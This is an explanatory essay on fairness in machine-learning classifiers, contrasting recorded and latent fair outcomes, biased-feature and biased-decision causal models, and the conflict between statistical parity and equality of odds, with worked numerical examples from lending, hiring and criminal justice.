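# Observed and latent fair outcomes: how bias enters a classifier and which fairness criterion fits each route

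## What is a fair outcome, and how can the recorded one differ from it?

A classifier is a rule that assigns people or things to categories using recorded information about them. Banks use classifiers to sort mortgage applicants by whether they are likely to repay. Courts and parole boards in the United States use them to rate how likely a person is to offend again. Most classifiers are built by supervised learning, in which a developer gathers past cases with recorded outcomes and a program searches for the rule that best reproduces those outcomes from the other information on file.

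Each person has recorded features X, such as income or the number of earlier arrests, and a recorded outcome Y, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The program receives many pairs (X, Y) and picks, from some family of candidate rules, the rule f with the smallest average loss. The loss grows as f(X) departs from Y. The classifier's prediction for a new person is Ŷ = f(X). Learning theory guarantees that, under suitable conditions, such a rule will do nearly as well on new people as the best possible rule. del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that doing well by this measure means reproducing whatever practices shaped the old records, including prejudice.

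The protected attribute, A, is the group a person belongs to, such as their sex or race, and it should not distort the decision. Some papers write it as S. Two groups are enough for most of the theory, and here group 0 is the less favoured one. Deleting A from the features does not prevent this distortion, because other features carry the same information. A home address often predicts race quite accurately, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*.

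### Arrest and offence

The fair outcome, Y*, is the outcome or score that the records would contain if bias had not affected them. It is the outcome we care about, but it may differ from the recorded one and is usually unobserved.

The standard example comes from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, became famous in 2016, when ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk rating. A judge wants to know whether a released person will commit another crime, but the files record whether the police arrested that person again. So Y is re-arrest, Y* is re-offence, and two people with the same chance of reoffending can have different chances of re-arrest.

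*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang et al., 2021) examines how far arrest differs from offending in violent crime, where many researchers had treated arrest as a nearly unbiased proxy. It uses about 3.5 million incidents that police agencies in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White, and computes the share that ended in arrest. Within a given state, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and forcible rape, but generally arrested White offenders at a higher rate for robbery and assault.

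Most readers will expect the opposite. Location explains much of the result, since arrest rates were lower in jurisdictions with larger shares of Black offenders. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Police may put fewer resources into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, and communities with a long history of over-policing may cooperate less. For drug and traffic offences, where police have more choice about whom to stop, the evidence that Fogliato and colleagues review shows a higher risk of arrest for racial minorities. Their own regressions also showed no single "effect of race", since the sign of the coefficient changed with the set of crimes included. All of these findings concern only crimes the police knew about. They suggest that one correction factor per group is unlikely to repair arrest data.

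A tool can therefore look fair as a predictor of re-arrest and be unfair, by the same measure, as a predictor of re-offence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, conclude from COMPAS that error rates are a bad way to measure the cost of fairness when the benchmark for errors is biased. They add that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. This slightly overstates the problem for violent crime, because victims' reports give a partial view that does not depend on arrests. Fogliato and colleagues cite work in which the racial make-up of the offenders whom victims describe roughly matches that of the people arrested. But a rough match in the totals does not mean that each offence had the same chance of leading to an arrest, and a classifier learns from the individual labels.

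### What kind of thing Y* is

Whether someone committed an offence is a matter of fact, even if nobody discovers it. In other settings, the fair outcome depends more on judgement. If Y is a loan officer's past decision, then Y* is the decision an unbiased officer would have made on the same application. To define Y* precisely, we have to specify what counts as bias.

Y* removes only the distortion introduced by measurement or decisions. It leaves in place the effects of earlier history, such as one group's lower incomes or worse schools, so an accurate record of an unjust society still counts as correct under this definition. Readers who think that history is the real unfairness will want a broader standard than Y*.

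*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which expresses bias mechanisms as short probabilistic programs, treats the recorded label as a noisy, biased copy of a fair label that nobody observes. The recorded label is positive if the fair label is positive and no negative bias changes it, or if the fair label is negative and a positive bias changes it. In a loan example, an applicant who should get the loan is recorded as refused whenever the noise changes the label. If the probability of this change depends on the applicant's group, the records are biased against one group as well as noisy.

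The same work distinguishes the biased-decision model, in which the outcome itself is distorted, from the biased-feature model, in which the outcome is sound but the features are distorted. In the biased-feature model, the outcome depends on sound underlying features X*, but the data contain only distorted versions of them, X. For example, a test score might understate the ability of people who take the test in a second language.

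### Independence and causal graphs

Two variables U and V are independent, written U ⊥ V, when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable W, written U ⊥ V | W, when the same holds among people who share a value of W:

P(U = u | V = v, W = w) = P(U = u | W = w) for all values u, v and w.

Shoe size and reading score rise together among primary-school children, but the link mostly disappears among children of exactly the same age. The two are therefore roughly independent given age.

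In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop. The graph represents what Loftus and colleagues, among many others, call a structural causal model, in which a function determines each variable's value from the values of its direct causes and an unobserved background factor. A missing arrow is an assumption too, often a stronger one than an arrow that is present, because it rules out a direct influence.

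Three small patterns make up every such graph.

In a chain, U → W → V, one variable affects another through a third. Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the autumn of 1973 are a well-worn example. The university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Yet each department admitted men and women at roughly the same rate, and a larger share of the women had applied to the most selective departments. The chain is sex → department → admission. Sex and admission are dependent overall and close to independent given the department. (Whether the result was *fair* is another matter. The original study blamed the way women's upbringing and education had steered them, and Loftus and colleagues agree that the causes of the choice matter.)

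In a fork, U ← W → V, one variable causes two others. Suppose a steady job makes people more likely to pay their rent on time and more likely to repay a loan, and nothing else connects rent payment and loan repayment. Late rent then predicts default in the whole population, but not among people with steady jobs or among people without them.

In a collider, U → W ← V, two variables cause a third, and conditioning on the third can create a dependence between its causes instead of removing one. For example, a scholarship might go to every student who has high grades or sporting talent, where half the students have each quality and the two are independent. Two thirds of the winners have sporting talent, but the share is 100% among winners *without* high grades, who must have won on sport, and 50% among winners with high grades. Restricting attention to winners has created a dependence that did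 not exist among students at large. Conditioning on something that the collider causes, such as attendance at the winners' dinner, has the same effect, though it is usually weaker.

These patterns give a rule for reading independences off a graph. If every path between two variables is closed, the graph implies that they are independent given whatever one has conditioned on. A path can run along arrows in either direction. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or a fork closes the path. A collider closes the path unless one conditions on it or on one of its effects.

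### Parity, odds and opportunity

The common fairness criteria are independence statements about the prediction Ŷ.

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, is Ŷ ⊥ A. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction it means equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Del Barrio and colleagues trace statistical parity to a rule of thumb that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission adopted in 1971, under which the selection rate of the less favoured group should be at least four fifths of the other group's. In an equivalent form common in Dutch practice, a group's share of the people selected should equal its share of the population (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026, *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*). Neither version contains Y, so an auditor can check parity without knowing anyone's true outcome, which is a large part of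 its appeal.

Equality of odds requires Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, which means that among people with the same outcome, the prediction is independent of group membership. For a yes-or-no outcome, this requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. The true positive rate, TPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of actual positives that the classifier marks positive. The false positive rate, FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of actual negatives that it marks positive. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, or Ŷ ⊥ A | Y = 1.

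A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome regardless of group, that is, when the outcome Y is independent of group membership A given the score. ProPublica complained that COMPAS had unequal error rates across groups, and the vendor defended the product on the ground that its scores were calibrated. When the groups' outcome rates differ, no score can both be calibrated and have equal error rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

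Equality of odds, equal opportunity and calibration are all defined relative to an outcome, so one must always say which. Written with Y, they concern the records, and written with Y*, they concern the truth behind the records. The distinction matters because a classifier can satisfy a criterion on Y by copying a biased record. If it copies the record perfectly, so that Ŷ = Y for everyone, its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups. It then satisfies equality of odds on Y while reproducing every past injustice in the record. Loftus and colleagues give the example of parole officers who too readily decide that members of a minority have violated their conditions. Neither equality of odds nor calibration prevents a classifier from repeating that bias.

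### Why parity and equality of odds conflict

A few lines of algebra show that it is generally impossible to impose both criteria, so we have to decide which one is right.

Write p₀ and p₁ for the base rates, the share of each group with a positive outcome, and q₀ and q₁ for the selection rates, the share of each group that the classifier marks positive. The people selected from a group are its correctly selected positives plus its wrongly selected negatives, so for group 1

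q₁ = p₁ × TPR + (1 − p₁) × FPR,

and likewise for group 0. Now suppose equality of odds holds, which means that the same TPR and the same FPR appear in both lines. Subtracting one line from the other gives

q₁ − q₀ = (p₁ − p₀) × (TPR − FPR).

The gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. Parity requires the gap in selection rates to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or the true and false positive rates are equal. In the second case, the classifier selects deserving and undeserving people at the same rate, so its output carries no information about the outcome.

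This is the binary case of Proposition 2.1 in del Barrio and colleagues. They state the proposition for outcomes of any kind, but it does not hold that generally (the proof in their appendix conditions on the group where it should condition on the outcome). With three outcome levels, the conflict can disappear. Suppose group 0 is 30% low, 40% middle and 30% high, while group 1 is 20% low, 60% middle and 20% high. In each group, the classifier selects nobody from the low level, half of the middle and everyone from the high. Both groups then have a selection rate of 50%, equality of odds holds, and the classifier is informative. For yes-or-no outcomes, which are the usual case, the derivation above holds.

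Under exact equality of odds, the gap between two groups' selection rates equals the gap between their base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. We can therefore calculate how much a limit on the selection-rate gap restricts the classifier. Suppose base rates are 20 percentage points apart and a regulator tolerates a gap of 5 points between selection rates. TPR − FPR can then be at most 0.25, and a classifier with so low a value is poor for most purposes.

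Bargh and colleagues reach the same result by geometry, and the picture is what they add. Plot each group as a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical. Fix the selection rate at q. The formula for q, rearranged, becomes

TPR = q/p − ((1 − p)/p) × FPR,

a straight line that slopes downwards, more steeply the lower the base rate p. Under parity both groups have the same q but different p, so there are two lines of different slope, and they cross once, at the point where FPR and TPR both equal q. That point lies on the diagonal of the plot, where lotteries live. A single point that serves both groups and keeps parity must be the crossing, so the only classifier that meets both criteria does no better than a random draw of a fraction q of everyone.

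Their worked example is a hypothetical bank that screens 8,000 mortgage applicants. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 repay on time, a base rate of one third. Of 2,000 young workers, 200 do, a base rate of one tenth. Four possible classifiers look like this, with the figure for experienced workers first and young workers second:

| Classifier | False positive rate | True positive rate | Selection rate | What holds |
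|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | both criteria, but no better than a lottery |
| B | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.43 / 0.34 | equality of odds only |
| C | 0.10 / 0.26 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.30 | parity and equal opportunity |
| D | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.45 / 0.80 | 0.35 / 0.35 | parity and equal false positive rates |

Classifier C shows that parity and equal opportunity can both hold even when base rates differ. But the false positive rates are then unequal, and the bank passes 26% of the young workers who will not repay on time, against 10% of the experienced ones. In D, the disparity is instead among good applicants. The screen passes 80% of the young workers who will repay and only 45% of the experienced ones.

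Some Dutch investigations have checked parity alone because they lacked true outcomes. Auditors who do this would miss the unequal error rates in C and D, where parity holds, and would flag B, where the error rates are equal. Bargh and colleagues therefore advise examining the base rates before relying on parity or enforcing it.

The advice is sound only if Y is reliable enough to compute a base rate from. They acknowledge that whether a borrower repaid is fairly objective, whereas past hiring decisions may contain the discrimination an audit is looking for. If the records are biased, the base rate computed from them will be too. The same algebra holds for Y*. Under equality of odds on Y*, the selection gap equals the gap in *fair* base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates, both computed on Y*. Two groups can have different base rates on Y but the same base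 rate on Y*, or the reverse. So the two criteria conflict relative to a given outcome, and the severity of the conflict depends on whether that outcome is Y or Y*.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past applicants in each of two groups. Its files list 500 approvals in group 1 and 300 in group 0, which are the recorded positives. Two different histories could have produced these files.

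In World One, 500 people in each group deserved approval. The lender's officers judged group 1 correctly but refused 200 people in group 0 who deserved approval. In World Two, 500 people in group 1 and 300 in group 0 deserved approval, and the officers approved exactly those people.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded positives (Y = 1), both worlds | 500 | 300 |
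| Fair positives (Y* = 1), World One | 500 | 500 |
| Fair positives (Y* = 1), World Two | 500 | 300 |
| Deserving applicants refused, World One | 0 | 200 |
| Deserving applicants refused, World Two | 0 | 0 |

The recorded base rates are 50% and 30% in both worlds, so someone who knows only each applicant's group and decision can't tell the worlds apart. Whether they could do so using the applicants' other features is a harder question.

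## What are the two basic models, and which independences do they imply?

The officers in World One introduced the bias when they made their decisions. Bias can also enter earlier, when someone measures people wrongly but the outcome itself is sound. Serrurier, Loubes and Pauwels proposed a causal model of each route in 2019, and del Barrio and colleagues adopt both in their review. They attach two conditional independences to each model, and they recommend statistical parity for the first and equality of odds for the second. Most of these independences hold only in special cases.

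### The printed conditions

In the biased-feature model, the outcome Y depends only on the fair features X*, and the protected attribute A biases the recorded features X. In the biased-decision model, customary practice turns a fair score Y* into a biased recorded outcome Y.

| Model | Conditions as printed | Remark printed with them |
|---|---|---|
| Biased features | X* ⊥ A given Y, and Y ⊥ A given X* | Neither X nor Y is independent of A |
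| Biased decisions | X ⊥ A given Y, and Y* ⊥ A given Y | The conditions do not make Y independent of A, even given X |

The review misprints "neither X nor Y" as "either X nor Y" in the first remark. Gordaliza Pastor's doctoral thesis, *Fair Learning*, includes the review as a chapter and corrects the error.

The verbal descriptions are enough to draw the graphs. For biased features, the arrows are X* → Y and X* → X ← A. For biased decisions, the arrows are Y* → Y ← A, and X is connected to Y* because the features carry information about merit.

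### Wolves on snow

The review's example of biased features comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced a method for explaining a classifier's individual predictions. The researchers hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then tested the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. In the model's terms, X* is the animal, X is the whole picture, Y is the species and A is the snow.

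The researchers built in this flaw on purpose, to see whether people would notice it. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and only 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with explanations of what had driven each prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

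Every label in this experiment was correct. The classifier went wrong because the pictures also contained snow, and the snow was correlated with the label. The example shows how a nuisance gets into the features, but not everything about it applies to people and groups, since snow is not a group that anyone belongs to and deserves no protection.

### When the first pair can hold

The biased-feature graph, drawn from the description alone, has only one path between A and Y. That path is closed because it runs through the collider X, so the graph implies that Y and A are independent. This contradicts the remark that Y depends on A. The remark can be true only if something also connects A to X*. Unequal schooling could do that among people, and the researchers' choice of photographs did it among the animals.

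Can both printed conditions hold once there is such a connection? Suppose there is some value x of the fair features at which both outcomes occur, so that some people with X* = x have Y = 1 and others have Y = 0. Under the first condition, the share of group 1 among recorded positives is the same at every value of X*, and so is its share among recorded negatives. Under the second, the share of group 1 among people with X* = x is the same for positives and negatives. Putting these together,

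P(A = 1 | Y = 1) = P(A = 1 | X* = x, Y = 1) = P(A = 1 | X* = x, Y = 0) = P(A = 1 | Y = 0).

The first and last terms are equal, so Y is independent of A. Base rates must therefore be equal whenever both outcomes are possible for at least one value of X*.

This is a case of the intersection property. If A is independent of U given V, and independent of V given U, then A is independent of U and V together. The property doesn't always hold, so textbooks usually guarantee it by assuming that every combination of values has positive probability. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes this assumption as "if all events may occur, then they may occur together".

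That assumption is stronger than necessary. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) surveys the known conditions and gives a sharper one that can be checked with a drawing. The drawing lists the values of X* in one column and the values of Y in another, with a line joining each pair that can occur together. If the drawing is connected, so that lines lead from any value to any other, the two conditions force A to be independent of both variables. When Y is binary, the drawing is disconnected only if each value of X* is joined to a single outcome, which means that X* determines Y exactly. If X* is also binary, a disconnected drawing means that X* and Y determine each other, so the fair feature carries the same information as the label.

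Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, extends the result to continuous measurements. In his counterexample, the first variable lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. The second is the first plus an error of at most 0.3. The third is close to 10 when the second is positive and close to 0 when it is negative. The third variable is independent of either of the others given the remaining one, yet it depends on both. This is because it depends only on which of the two separate ranges the others lie in, and knowing either of them is enough to determine that.

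The animals fit this exception. An animal's appearance determines its species, so Y is a function of X*, and once we know the appearance, the snow adds no information about the species. The second condition therefore holds. The first also holds if wolves on snow look like wolves on grass, but it would fail if the wolves on snow were mostly a paler northern kind. Both conditions can then hold even if wolves appear on snow far more often than huskies do, which makes Y depend strongly on A.

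Lending does not meet both conditions. Suppose 90% of borrowers with steady incomes repay and 40% of the others do, whatever their group. Suppose also that 600 of 1,000 people in group 1 have steady incomes, compared with 300 of 1,000 in group 0. The second condition holds by construction. In group 1, 540 steady earners and 160 others repay, so 77% of those who repay have steady incomes. In group 0, 270 steady earners and 280 others repay, so the share is 49%. Income therefore depends on group among people who repaid, so the first condition fails. It would hold if the two groups had the same mix of incomes, but then their repayment rates would also be equal.

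The first condition can fail even when X* determines Y exactly. Suppose everyone with a skill of 60 or more can do a job and nobody else can. Group 1 has 100 people at each of the skill levels 50, 60 and 70. Group 0 has 150 people at 50, 100 at 60 and 50 at 70. Half of the qualified people in group 1 are at the top level, compared with a third in group 0. The condition allows the groups to differ in how many people qualify, but it requires qualified people to have the same distribution of skill in both groups, and likewise for unqualified people.

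The first pair therefore suits recognition tasks, where good enough features determine the answer. It does not suit forecasts of repayment or reoffending when base rates differ, because people with identical prospects often have different outcomes. For forecasts, it is safer to drop X* ⊥ A | Y from the biased-feature model and keep Y ⊥ A | X*, which follows from assuming that the outcome depends only on the fair features.

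### A refusal has two possible causes

The second pair fails because merit and group both affect the record in the biased-decision model. This makes Y a collider, so merit and group are generally dependent given Y. The condition Y* ⊥ A | Y would require people with the same record to be equally deserving on average, whichever group they belong to.

In World One, for example, each group had 500 deserving applicants out of 1,000, so Y* was independent of A. We can now sort the applicants by what the officers decided.

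| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positives (Y = 1) | 500 | 300 |
| Deserving among them | 500 (100%) | 300 (100%) |
| Recorded negatives (Y = 0) | 500 | 700 |
| Deserving among them | 0 (0%) | 200 (29%) |

Among recorded negatives, 0 of 500 people in group 1 were deserving, against 200 of 700 in group 0. A refused applicant from group 1 must have been undeserving, because the officers judged that group correctly. A refused applicant from group 0 may have been undeserving or may have met a prejudiced officer. The dependence appears only among the refusals because the officers' only mistake was to refuse deserving applicants. In World Two the condition does hold, but only because nobody was biased, so Y* equals Y for everyone and knowing Y tells us a person's merit exactly.

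Like Y*, X is not independent of A given Y. Suppose that 80% of deserving applicants and 20% of undeserving ones have a good credit grade, in both groups. In World One, 100 of the 500 refused applicants in group 1 have a good grade, or 20%. In group 0, 260 of the 700 refused applicants have a good grade (100 undeserving and 160 deserving), or 37%.

When officers apply different cut-offs to a graded score, the dependence can appear among both positive and negative decisions. Hinnefeld and Mammo (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, created such records artificially. They started with a score for how likely a person was to sign up for a state agency's services. Their unbiased label was positive from about 0.5 for everyone, while their biased label was positive from 0.3 for white people and from 0.7 for Black people. For one experiment, they kept only the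 white people in their data and assigned race labels at random, which made the score independent of the assigned race.

If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the people this rule marks positive would have an average score of 0.65 in the white group and 0.85 in the Black group. Among those it marks negative, the averages would be 0.15 and 0.35. Black people would have the higher average within each recorded class even though the two groups have the same scores overall. Anyone recorded as positive with a score of 0.5 would have to be labelled white.

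### What the second pair assumes about merit

Colliders only *generally* create dependence, so one can ask what a biased record would have to look like for Y* ⊥ A | Y to hold anyway. Write p₀ and p₁ for the recorded base rates, as before, and b₀ and b₁ for the fair ones. Let u be the share of recorded positives who are deserving and v the share of recorded negatives who are. Under the printed condition, u and v are the same in both groups, so

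b₁ = p₁ × u + (1 − p₁) × v,

and likewise for group 0. Subtracting gives

b₁ − b₀ = (p₁ − p₀) × (u − v).

Suppose the two groups are equally deserving, so the left side is zero. Then either the recorded base rates are also equal, or u = v and the record carries no information about merit. In the first case, merit and record have the same joint distribution in both groups, which means the officers treated both groups alike. So if the groups are equally deserving and the record carries any information about merit, the printed condition rules out the bias the model is supposed to describe.

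Bias can exist even when the condition holds, if the groups differ in merit by exactly the right amount. World Three is an example, with the same recorded totals as the other two worlds.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deserving | 550 | 410 |
| Deserving applicants approved | 450 (82%) | 270 (66%) |
| Undeserving applicants approved | 50 (11%) | 30 (5%) |
| Deserving share of all approvals | 90% | 90% |
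| Deserving share of all refusals | 20% | 20% |

The officers favour group 1 at every level of merit, but the deserving share is the same in both groups among approvals and among refusals. The fair gap is 14 percentage points, or 0.7 times the recorded gap of 20 points. If 20 more people in group 0 had been deserving and the officers had approved the same fractions of deserving and undeserving applicants, these shares would differ between the groups. Causal researchers call a distribution faithful to a graph when every independence in it follows from the graph (Peters's definition). World Three is unfaithful because its independence comes from two effects that happen to cancel.

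The remark printed with the second pair is correct, since World Three satisfies Y* ⊥ A | Y and its recorded approval rates still differ by group. But the condition has little to do with biased decisions. When the record is informative and group 0's recorded base rate is lower, imposing the condition means assuming that group 0 deserves approval less often.

### Arrows that would make it true

For a graph to imply Y* ⊥ A | Y, Y must be the middle node of a chain or a fork, not a collider, which leaves three ways to arrange the arrows.

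Two of them, Y* → Y → A and Y* ← Y → A, have an arrow from the record into the protected attribute, but a loan officer's decision does not change an applicant's sex or race. Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021) note in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* that researchers usually take sensitive features to be roots of the causal graph, with no arrows entering them. There may be exceptions, such as an immigration status that follows from an official decision, but people usually have other cases in mind.

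The remaining arrangement is A → Y → Y*, in which the decision produces the merit. It does not fit here because Y* is the outcome that would have been recorded without bias, which cannot be a consequence of the biased record. The arrangement could coherently describe ability after schooling. For example, a school might admit pupils partly by group and then teach the admitted ones so well that they become the better students. Group would then affect later ability only through admission, so ability would be independent of group given admission.

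X ⊥ A | Y would likewise require the features to follow from the record, or the record to shape group membership. But income and credit history normally exist before the lender decides.

In the husky experiment, there was an arrow from label to attribute because the researchers chose the backgrounds to match the species. All the training wolves were on snow and none of the huskies were, so the label determined A. Any variable is therefore independent of A given the label. With correct labels (Y* = Y), those 20 photographs satisfy all four printed conditions, including those of the biased-decision model, even though nobody had made a biased decision about them. The pattern came from the choice of which pictures to include, and such selection is a separate source of bias.

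### A condition that fits biased decisions

If A has no connection to merit, the graph Y* → Y ← A implies plain independence, Y* ⊥ A. This model, World One, requires equal fair base rates. A less demanding version lets groups differ in the features that legitimately determine merit, such as income or debt. The graph then contains the chain A → X → Y*, and the condition becomes Y* ⊥ A | X.

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) build on this second version in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*. They call Y* the desert decision, which is the decision a person deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities. In their loan example, a person deserves the loan if a score, computed from non-sensitive characteristics plus an independent error, passes a threshold. Group membership enters only when the bank makes its actual decision. So among applicants with the same characteristics,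 the desert decision is independent of group, but the actual decision may not be.

In support, they cite an American appeals court, which in 1996 described the central question in a discrimination case as "whether the employer would have taken the same action" had the employee's race been different and everything else the same. They also point out that the condition does not define what people deserve, since a coin toss satisfies it but does not make anyone deserve a loan.

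The condition also involves a value judgement, because Y* still reflects any past discrimination that shaped the features in X. A society might also decide that a disadvantaged group deserves extra support, in which case A should influence Y*. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in an extension, in which the decision-maker must specify in advance how large the influence should be.

For the step from Y* to Y, they assume that group 0 never receives a favourable decision it does not deserve, and that group 1 is never denied one it does deserve. They argue that this is often a reasonable approximation. World One satisfies both conditions.

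A field experiment that Bertrand and Mullainathan reported in 2004 comes close to a pure biased-decision model. They sent fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised jobs, with Black-sounding or White-sounding names assigned at random. Because of the randomisation, a résumé's quality could not depend on the name, so Y* was independent of A. Zhang and colleagues recount that callbacks favoured the White-sounding names, with no sign of reverse discrimination. If the one-sided assumption is right, the deserving applicants among the résumés that got no callback all had Black-sounding names and were passed over because of them. Among the rejected résumés, Black-sounding names would therefore appear to go with better candidates.

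### A test that understates skill

Return now to biased features, and suppose that a test understates the skill of everyone in group 0 by 10 points and measures group 1 correctly. The outcome is sound and depends only on skill. In symbols,

X = X* − 10 for group 0, and X = X* for group 1.

A learner that has access to A can undo this completely by adding 10 points to every score in group 0, which recovers X*. It can estimate the 10 points from data. Suppose each point of skill adds half a point to a worker's later performance rating. Given enough data, a regression of the rating on the test score and group membership will give coefficients of 0.5 for each recorded point and 5 for belonging to group 0. Dividing 5 by 0.5 gives the 10 missing points. *Eliminating latent discrimination* states the general principle that, in linear regression, keeping the sensitive feature in the model separates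 its effect from the effects of features correlated with it.

More generally, Bénesse and colleagues write a recorded feature as X = φ(U, A), where U is a hidden variable and φ is an unknown function. Let U be the fair feature. If φ maps different values of U to different values of X within each group, then X and A together contain the same information as U and A. A shift of 10 points meets this condition, but a test that only reports pass or fail does not, because it gives many levels of skill the same result, even within a group.

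The correction works only if the outcome is sound, that is, if Y ⊥ A | X*. Suppose supervisors also mark group 0 down by 5 rating points out of prejudice. The two biases then cancel in the regression, and group membership appears to have no effect, although both the test and the ratings are unfair. If the test were accurate and only the supervisors were biased, the regression would give group 0 a coefficient of −5, and removing it would be the right repair. In the original example, where only the test is biased, removing the coefficient of +5 would bring back the 10-point error. Whether the learner should use A therefore depends on which causal model is true.

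Suppose A is hidden and each group has 300 people, 100 at each of the skill levels 50, 60 and 70. Anyone with a skill of 60 or more can do the job. Group 1's recorded scores are 50, 60 and 70, and group 0's are 40, 50 and 60. The people with a recorded score of 50 are then 100 unqualified people from group 1 and 100 qualified people from group 0, who cannot be told apart by score alone.

| Rule | Hired from group 1 | Hired from group 0 | Mistakes |
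|---|---|---|---|
| Sees A: pass mark 60 for group 1, 50 for group 0 | 200, all qualified | 200, all qualified | None |
| A hidden: pass mark 60 | 200, all qualified | 100, all qualified | 100 qualified people in group 0 rejected |
| A hidden: pass mark 50 | 300, of whom 100 unqualified | 200, all qualified | 100 unqualified people in group 1 hired |

When the group is hidden, every pass mark leads to at least 100 mistakes, and each of the two best marks treats the groups unequally. Holding both groups to the same standard of skill requires different pass marks. Other features could help if they reveal the group. For instance, a learner given home addresses may partly reconstruct A and partly correct the scores, with the best results for people whose address is typical of their group.

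Random error in the test sets another limit, and this one remains even when the learner sees A. Suppose a score also goes up or down by luck. After adding the 10 points, the learner knows only roughly how skilled a person is. Its best estimate then lies between the person's corrected score and the average of their group. If skill and luck both follow a bell curve, the estimate is

group average + k × (corrected score − group average),

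where k is the variance of skill divided by the sum of the variances of skill and luck.

If both groups have the same spread of skill and the same amount of luck, the estimates are less accurate for everyone, but they treat the groups alike only if the group averages are also equal. With averages of 60 and 50 and k = 0.5, a corrected score of 70 becomes an estimate of 65 in the first group and 60 in the second. Two people with the same skill and the same luck therefore get different predictions because their groups have different averages, even though the learner has removed the 10-point distortion perfectly.

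Unequal amounts of luck cause a disparity even between groups with identical skills. Suppose skill in both groups averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10, but luck has a standard deviation of 5 in group 1 and 10 in group 0, perhaps because the test suits group 0 badly in several ways. Then k is 0.8 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 0. An employer who hires everyone with an estimated skill of at least 75 requires a corrected score of 78.75 from group 1 and 90 from group 0. About 4.7% of group 1 and 1.7% of group 0 pass, although 6.7% of each group have a skill of 75 or more. The distortion here is a loss of information about group 0, which no adjustment to the scores can recover. The employer would need a better test or a second one.

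The 10 points may also be only an average. Suppose half of group 0 take the test in a second language and lose 20 points, while the other half lose none. A learner given group membership but not language will add 10 points to everybody in group 0, leaving the first half 10 points too low and the second half 10 points too high.

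## Which criterion does each model call for?

The point of separating the two models is to choose a fairness criterion. In a single sentence, Del Barrio and colleagues recommend statistical parity for biased features and equality of odds for biased decisions, especially where "ground truth is available for historical decisions". Ground truth is a measurement of the outcome that we trust to equal or approximate Y*. The paper derives neither recommendation from its conditions on the models, and each one needs an unstated assumption.

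### The best case for the published pairing

In the biased-features model, if the fair features are independent of group, so is the outcome, because it depends only on those features. A classifier that used only the fair features would then select both groups at the same rate. If the selection rates differ, either the features are distorted or the classifier is using group membership directly. In the earlier example of a test that understates group 0's skill, a single pass mark of 60 led to twice as many hires from group 1, although the groups were equally qualified. Checking for parity reveals this disparity without requiring data on who was qualified.

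In the biased-decision model, the recorded decision Y can't serve as the standard because it contains the bias. But suppose a lender asks independent reviewers to re-examine a sample of old applications without knowing the applicants' groups. If we trust the reviewers' verdicts as ground truth, we can check whether deserving applicants had the same chance of approval in both groups, and whether undeserving applicants did too. This criterion, equality of odds on Y*, is a sensible target. Del Barrio and colleagues may have meant it, since they describe equality of odds as conditional on the "true value of the target", but their formula conditions on Y.

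### What the printed conditions imply

According to the remark accompanying the biased-feature model, the outcome does depend on group, so the assumption that made parity attractive no longer holds. Suppose 80 of 100 animals photographed on snow and 20 of 100 photographed on grass are wolves, the rest are huskies, and every label is correct. A perfect classifier answers "wolf" for 80% of the snow pictures and 20% of the grass pictures, which satisfies equality of odds but fails parity. To reach 50% in both settings, it would have to classify 30 wolves on snow as huskies and 30 huskies on grass as wolves.

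The condition X* ⊥ A | Y also supports equality of odds. If the fair features are independent of group given the outcome, then so is any prediction computed from them alone. This gives Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, which is what equality of odds requires. The printed conditions for biased features therefore lead to the criterion that the review recommends for biased decisions.

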